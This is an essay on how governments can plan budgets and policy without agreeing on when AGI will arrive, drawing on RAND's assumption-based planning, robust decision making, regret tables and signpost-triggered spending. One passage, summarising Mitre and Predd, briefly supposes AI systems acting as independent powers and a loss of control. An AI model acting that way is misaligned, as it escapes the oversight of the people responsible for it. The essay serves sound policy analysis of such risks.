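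Governments may be able to influence the date in other ways. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026) describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown therefore resemble the CBO's budget projections, which assume that the law will not change. Such forecasts help officials see what might happen without new policies, and can turn out wrong because officials acted on them.

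AI also differs from war because its early arrival could bring large benefits. A government that wrongly assumes slow AI progress may collect more tax than it expected, even as it struggles with harm from AI. A government that wrongly assumes peace gets no such offsetting benefit.

A legislature can also require a company in its own country to report how fast its AI is improving, whereas Britain could not order Germany to publish its aircraft production in 1934. OpenAI has proposed that laboratories track and disclose signs of recursive self-improvement. For now, METR's access depends on what companies choose to allow. Countries with no leading AI company have less power to demand this information and would have to rely on allies or published research, much as they do for foreign weapons.

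The hardest difference for planners is that AI may have no start date, whereas Britain knew on 3 September 1939 that it was at war. Turner described AI as "spiky", meaning it can already be superintelligent in mathematics while lacking some common sense. Mowshowitz lists several later points that people might mean by a timeline, including when AI takes over AI research and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, though this last point could pass unnoticed.

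People can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached even when it is defined numerically. Anthropic has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a range extending well below and above two, and attributed most but not all of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

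## Planning methods that do not rest on one premise

Officials who cannot agree on when AGI will arrive, or on how they would recognise it, still have to approve budgets. Researchers at RAND have developed methods for doing this without settling either question. In these methods, planners write down the assumptions a plan depends on and decide in advance what they will do if one turns out to be false.

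### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, which wanted to plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explain that military planners usually extended current trends into a single most likely future. They thought this was reasonable during the Cold War but risky once the Soviet Union had collapsed. Their method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

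1. Find the assumptions behind the plan, including those nobody wrote down. An assumption is important if planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false.
2. Pick out the important assumptions that a plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Define shaping actions, which make the failure less likely, or more likely if the organisation would welcome it.
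5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes the assumptions that pass the first two steps as "load-bearing" and vulnerable.

People who look for events that could break an assumption tend to slip back into predicting what will happen. To prevent this, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what the army now did. One expert asked whether the United States was still the world's policeman. The questions gave the researchers a list of plausible changes to compare with the army's assumptions.

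Planners should also be slow to remove unlikely events from the list. The US Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That changed when the Soviet threat disappeared, which had not seemed the most likely cause.

Dewar and colleagues illustrate signposts and hedging with the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, but they might fall if better relations with Moscow led European countries to drop an informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore watched for Soviet politicians who might open up the economy, and listed Mikhail Gorbachev among them. The company also worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

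This account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell, so it may be flattering. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works. Even years of watching one plan would not be enough without a competing plan to compare it with.

### Applying the steps to "no AGI before 2040"

Suppose a government assumes that AGI will not arrive before 2040. It therefore plans to start building a national testing laboratory in 2030 and open it in 2036, to recruit office staff at the usual rate, and to let AI companies guard their own systems.

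The plan also contains unwritten assumptions, including that the government would soon find out if a company built AGI and that no foreign intelligence service would steal it first. To see which parts of the plan depend on the 2040 date, officials can suppose that AGI arrives in 2031. The laboratory would open five years late and the recruitment plan would need rewriting, but the bridge repair programme would hardly change. The transport ministry can therefore leave AGI out of its bridge budget.

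Forecasts differ so widely that the assumption about AGI could fail before 2040. Planners should list several ways it might fail, because some would give more warning than others. If companies gradually automate their own research, an inspector inside one of them might see AGI coming a year or two ahead. If a small laboratory finds a much better method, there might be no warning. Weaker AI might also replace enough office workers to ruin the recruitment plan by 2033, even though the assumption about AGI would still be true.

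Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. The government might choose these three, with invented thresholds:

- Independent evaluators find that AI completes month-long software projects 80 per cent of the time.
- Inspectors confirm that AI directs more than half of the research at a leading company.
- The statistics office finds that employment in any of five named office jobs has fallen by 10 per cent in a year, without a recession.

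Somebody has to monitor each signpost. The first would also require a new test, because METR's does not reliably cover tasks that long.

Ministers have to decide whether they want the assumption to hold before they choose shaping actions. A government that fears early AGI could seek an international agreement to slow development, while one that wants the benefits sooner could fund more research. A small country with no leading AI company has little influence over when AGI arrives, so it depends more on hedging.

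To find hedging actions, staff write a detailed account of a world in which AGI arrives in 2031, decide what the government would need at that point, and work back to what it must do now. The government might need trained inspectors, a secure place to test AI and the legal power to enter a data centre. Dewar and colleagues strongly favour inventing such worlds, although they base this more on experience than on logic.

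The government can delay some actions. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could foresee it, and how long the response would take. If the signposts give two years' warning, the government can wait for them before setting up an emergency AI team that takes one year to assemble, but it has to start work on a laboratory that takes six years before they appear.

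The government may, however, be able to split the laboratory project into two stages. Suppose that finding a site, connecting it to the power grid and training the core staff take four of the six years but only a tenth of the money. The government can do that work now and delay the remaining two years of construction until a signpost appears, provided that it can then release the rest of the money immediately.

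### Robust decision making

Assumption-Based Planning relies on people to imagine how a plan might fail. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computer models to search for failures. It suits what planners call deep uncertainty. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes this as a situation in which people's goals conflict and nobody can determine how likely any given set of future conditions is.

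Analysts first agree with decision-makers on the goals, the available strategies and the main uncertainties. They run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions that its failures have in common. Then they change the strategies to deal with those conditions and test them again. They want a strategy that gives acceptable results in most futures, even if some other strategy would do better in any particular one.

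The US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River used the method in a 2012 study of the river, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Water planners had traditionally assumed that future flows would resemble past ones, but climate research had cast doubt on this. The analysts took flows from historical records, evidence of ancient climates and climate models, and combined them with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules. This produced 23,508 futures, each running to 2060.

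One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. Under existing management, the lake was at risk of falling below that level if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The historical record already included such conditions, so officials could take the danger seriously whichever climate model they believed.

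The analysts then tested four packages of measures, such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. A simulated manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the previous five years' flow, and bought the next measure on the package's list only when these fell below set thresholds. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that prioritized the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well.

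No strategy was best in every future. Buying every measure at once wasted money in wet futures, and keeping the existing rules failed in dry ones. Strategies with thresholds did better across the range, although some still meant buying too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. The states and the Bureau then developed the measures they were least likely to regret. In later work at RAND, Evan Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30 per cent, the measures in the study would probably not be enough.

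The Bureau still plans this way. For the period after 2026, it is using 400 possible sequences of river flow, according to *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025). The aim is to identify conditions that lead to bad results, not to predict the future.

The Bureau already had a detailed model of the river, its dams and its users. Nobody has a comparable model of how AGI would affect an economy or a war, so if a government simulated 23,508 AI futures, the results would depend mostly on what the programmers had assumed. A government can still compare strategies across a few futures by hand.

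### A regret table for AI

Planners can compare strategies without giving odds by looking at regret, the extra cost of a strategy compared with the best one for the future that actually happens. The costs below are invented and include the money spent on preparation and the harm from being unready. Regrets are in brackets.

| Strategy | Late AI | Middle | Early AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
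| Assume late | 0 (0) | 40 (25) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Assume early | 30 (30) | 20 (5) | 20 (0) | 30 |
| Staged preparation | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |

A government that assumes AI will come late pays no more than it had to if it is right, but 80 more if AI comes early. Staged preparation means doing the slow, cheap work now and the rest when signposts appear. Its largest regret is 20, the lowest in the table, so it is the best choice under a rule that minimises the largest regret.

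Officials who are willing to give odds can compare average costs instead. Suppose the middle case has a 30 per cent chance and early AI has a chance of p, which leaves 0.7 − p for late AI. The average costs are:

Assume early: 30(0.7 − p) + 20(0.3) + 20p = 27 − 10p

Staged preparation: 10(0.7 − p) + 15(0.3) + 40p = 11.5 + 30p

Assuming early is cheaper on average once p passes about 39 per cent. Two ministers who trust different forecasters could therefore disagree about which strategy is cheaper on average, but both would choose staged preparation if they wanted to limit their largest regret.

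If the middle case has a 30 per cent chance, assuming that AI will come late never costs less on average than staged preparation. It would be the cheapest strategy only if officials were very confident that AI would come late. With the middle case at 10 per cent, for example, the chance of early AI would have to be below about 9 per cent.

A well-known flaw of the regret rule is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone adds a fourth strategy, a crash programme that costs 60 if AI is late or in the middle but only 5 if it is early. The rule would reject this programme because its largest regret is 60. But the programme lowers the best possible cost for early AI from 20 to 5, which raises the largest regret for staged preparation to 35, while the largest regret for assuming early AI stays at 30. The government would then switch from staged preparation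 to assuming early AI. Officials should therefore look at the whole table and check whether the choice stays the same when they change the list of strategies or the costs.

### Proposals for AI that assume no date

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out five national security problems that AGI could create. It might produce a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power between countries, or help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might act as independent powers, and the arrival of AGI might make the world less stable. In March, Mitre asked senators what the government would do if a company could suddenly supply the equivalent of a million top programmers (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*).

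Mitre told RAND in an interview that a sensible strategy should not "over-optimize for any one" of the problems he and Predd list. A Manhattan Project for AGI might keep the United States in the lead, but it could also provoke China to race and make the world less stable. A moratorium might prevent a loss of control, but it could let another country move ahead. Mitre and Predd did not guess when AGI would arrive, or whether it would. Officials can use the list to test a policy for side effects, but not to decide how much to spend or when.

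In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two other RAND researchers, propose a strategy for the years before AGI. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win a race to AGI or slow it down. In a RAND (2026) podcast, they compare the transition to "shooting the rapids", where surviving the trip is a large part of the task.

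Frelinger and Mueller borrowed the word "rideout" from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it. By the late 1960s, their nuclear forces were much more likely to survive a first strike, so leaders had less reason to act in haste during a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller hope resilience would give leaders more time in the same way.

The strategy does not need a date for AGI, but it does assume that the first country to build AGI would not gain overwhelming power within weeks. If it did, resilience would give its rivals little extra time. Frelinger and Mueller think the transition could last longer than some people imagine, because AI is developing unevenly. A government that adopts their strategy should therefore treat a sudden, broad jump in capability as a signpost.

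In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises their discussion. Participants proposed watching for AI that automates much of research and development, works independently for long periods or contributes significantly to military decisions. These signs are more relevant to security than an exam score, but the report gives no thresholds, so two officials could disagree about whether the same system had automated "much" of research.

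Participants also wanted "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful whenever AGI arrived. They suggested more war games and contingency plans, government experts who can test AI, secure channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Each would cost money even if AI progress stalled, so "low-regret" would be a better name. The actions look cheap beside the large AGI projects others have proposed, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Future of Life Institute, which co-organised and funded the meeting, campaigns for stronger limits on AI, so the participants may not have been a cross-section of opinion.

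Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, offer a more detailed framework in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They ask whether AI will progress towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or concentrating on using what exists. The two possible answers to each question combine to give eight possible worlds.

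The best policy can depend on the scenario. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it, the proposed response is to tighten chip export controls as far as they can be enforced and perhaps consider a new Manhattan Project. If AI levels off and is easy to copy, export controls are much less useful and could hurt American companies trying to spread their systems abroad. Computing power, energy, skilled people and alliances are useful in most of the scenarios.

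Sullivan and Feldman ask officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case, rather than treat all eight equally. Planning still starts from a single premise, but officials write down the alternatives and check which policies would also work in them, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that another world was becoming more likely.

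The framework leaves out timing. Superintelligence arriving in 2028 and superintelligence arriving in 2045 fall into the same category, but a laboratory with a six-year lead time would be too late for the first and early for the second. To use the framework for a budget, officials would have to add dates and lead times.

### Budget tools

Governments already have four kinds of budget rule that can put these methods into practice.

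The simplest method is a contingency reserve. Britain's Treasury paid the extra costs of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan from a central reserve, on top of the ordinary defence budget. When roadside bombs were killing soldiers in lightly protected vehicles, the Ministry of Defence used this money to buy the heavily armoured Mastiff. An American company was already making the basic vehicle, so the first ones arrived within months. A reserve gives a government money in an emergency but cannot make up for years of missing construction or training. The EU's plan to leave more of its next budget uncommitted has the same limit.

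Staged contracts let a government stop paying for projects that fail. In 2006 NASA agreed to help two companies develop spacecraft to supply the International Space Station, and paid them only as they met set milestones. Rocketplane Kistler could have received $207 million but failed to raise enough private money, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million. It then gave $170 million to Orbital Sciences, whose spacecraft reached the station in 2013. SpaceX, the other original partner, had reached it in 2012.

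The Environment Agency published London's flood plan, *Thames Estuary 2100*, in 2012. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of flood defences, and reviews the plan in full every ten years, with a shorter review in between. After the first full review, in 2023, it moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The plan gives officials until about 2040 to choose how to protect London in the long term, which leaves roughly 30 years for construction.

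American unemployment insurance includes spending that starts automatically when a signpost is reached. Under a 1970 law, a state pays up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming unemployment benefits reaches 5 per cent and is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The federal government normally pays half. Officials calculate the figures every week, and Congress does not have to pass a new law in each recession.

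A government could combine these tools for its AI laboratory. It could buy the site and train the core staff now, sign a building contract that either side can end after the design stage, and review the plan every June. Parliament could approve the construction money in advance, on condition that two of the three signposts appear.

### Disputed signposts

A precise signpost may still measure the wrong thing. In 2017 the World Bank set up pandemic insurance that would pay poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. For Ebola, one condition was at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but very few across the border, so the insurance paid nothing. It paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic.

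The American unemployment rule had a similar fault. After the financial crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so states were about to lose the extra benefits while many people still needed them. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare their current unemployment rates with those from three years earlier.

A vaguer signpost leaves room for judgement but is easier to dispute. Dewar and colleagues asked how the US Army would know if the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Neither one peacekeeping mission nor seven in a row would prove it. They suggest treating each case as evidence for or against the change, and deciding how much evidence is enough.

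Governments can do this for AI by tying small sums to weak evidence and large sums to strong evidence. A government might fund ten more inspectors when one signpost is passed and a laboratory when two are. It could also let a named official release funds when no signpost has been passed, as long as the official explains the decision to parliament. This power would go further than the 1928 duty to ask for a review of the Ten Year Rule.

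Companies may also try to influence the signposts. A company that wants government contracts could train a model to do well on a public test, and one that fears regulation could keep its best model out of the test. Governments can reduce this problem by using secret test questions and inspectors who have access to unreleased models. They will probably need legal powers to guarantee that access, since a company could otherwise withdraw it if it dislikes the results.

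### Raided reserves and half-measures

Governments find other uses for money that sits unused. In August 2019, during the hurricane season, the US Department of Homeland Security moved $155 million from its disaster relief fund to pay for immigration hearings on the Mexican border. The department said enough would remain for disasters. A finance minister facing a deficit can make the same argument for drawing on an AI reserve every year that AGI does not arrive.

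Legislatures can make a reserve harder to divert by requiring a vote before anyone spends it on something else. But a strict rule can block a good use that nobody foresaw. Governments can avoid part of the problem by spending early on things that are hard to reverse, such as training inspectors or building grid connections. These have running costs, but a minister gains much less by cutting them than by emptying a fund.

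A more serious objection is that a government that prepares for everything may prepare badly for all of it. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. No budget could pay for complete preparation for each of them. Sullivan and Feldman want a ready plan for each of their eight worlds, and officials who must keep eight plans up to date may not do any of them well.

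Some projects are also useless when only partly complete. A quarter of a secure data centre cannot protect anything, and three inspectors cannot examine five companies at once. In the regret table, staged preparation is the best choice only because it costs 40 if AI comes early. If half-finished projects raised that cost above 50, its largest regret would be more than 30, and assuming that AI will come early would be the better choice under the same rule.

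Good staging therefore means finishing the parts that save time later and not starting the others. The government in the example should complete the site and the staff training, but it should not build a quarter of the laboratory. If a project has no cheap early stage that saves time, officials have to estimate the odds to decide whether to pay for all of it now.

### When AI moves faster than review

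The Environment Agency can review London's flood defences every ten years because the sea rises slowly, but at recent rates the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about three times between annual reviews. Budgets are slow to reflect new plans. Dewar and colleagues noted that the US Army's planning could not affect its budget for the next two years.

More frequent reviews would help only a little, because officials would spend much of their time preparing them and would still have to wait for the money. Automatic triggers can work faster if the legislature has already approved the spending and someone measures the signpost every month. Triggers are unlikely to help if AI can advance from the signpost to AGI in less time than the response takes. In that case, the rule from Assumption-Based Planning is that the government should act before any signpost appears or accept that it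 will be unprepared.

Planners can also set triggers to go off earlier, but this causes more false alarms. When Bloom tested this for the Colorado River, earlier triggers reduced the number of futures in which the system missed its goals but widened the range of possible costs. An AI trigger would involve the same trade-off. A government can accept several false alarms if each one means hiring 20 inspectors who can do other useful work, but it should wait for stronger evidence before building a $10 billion data centre that might not be needed.
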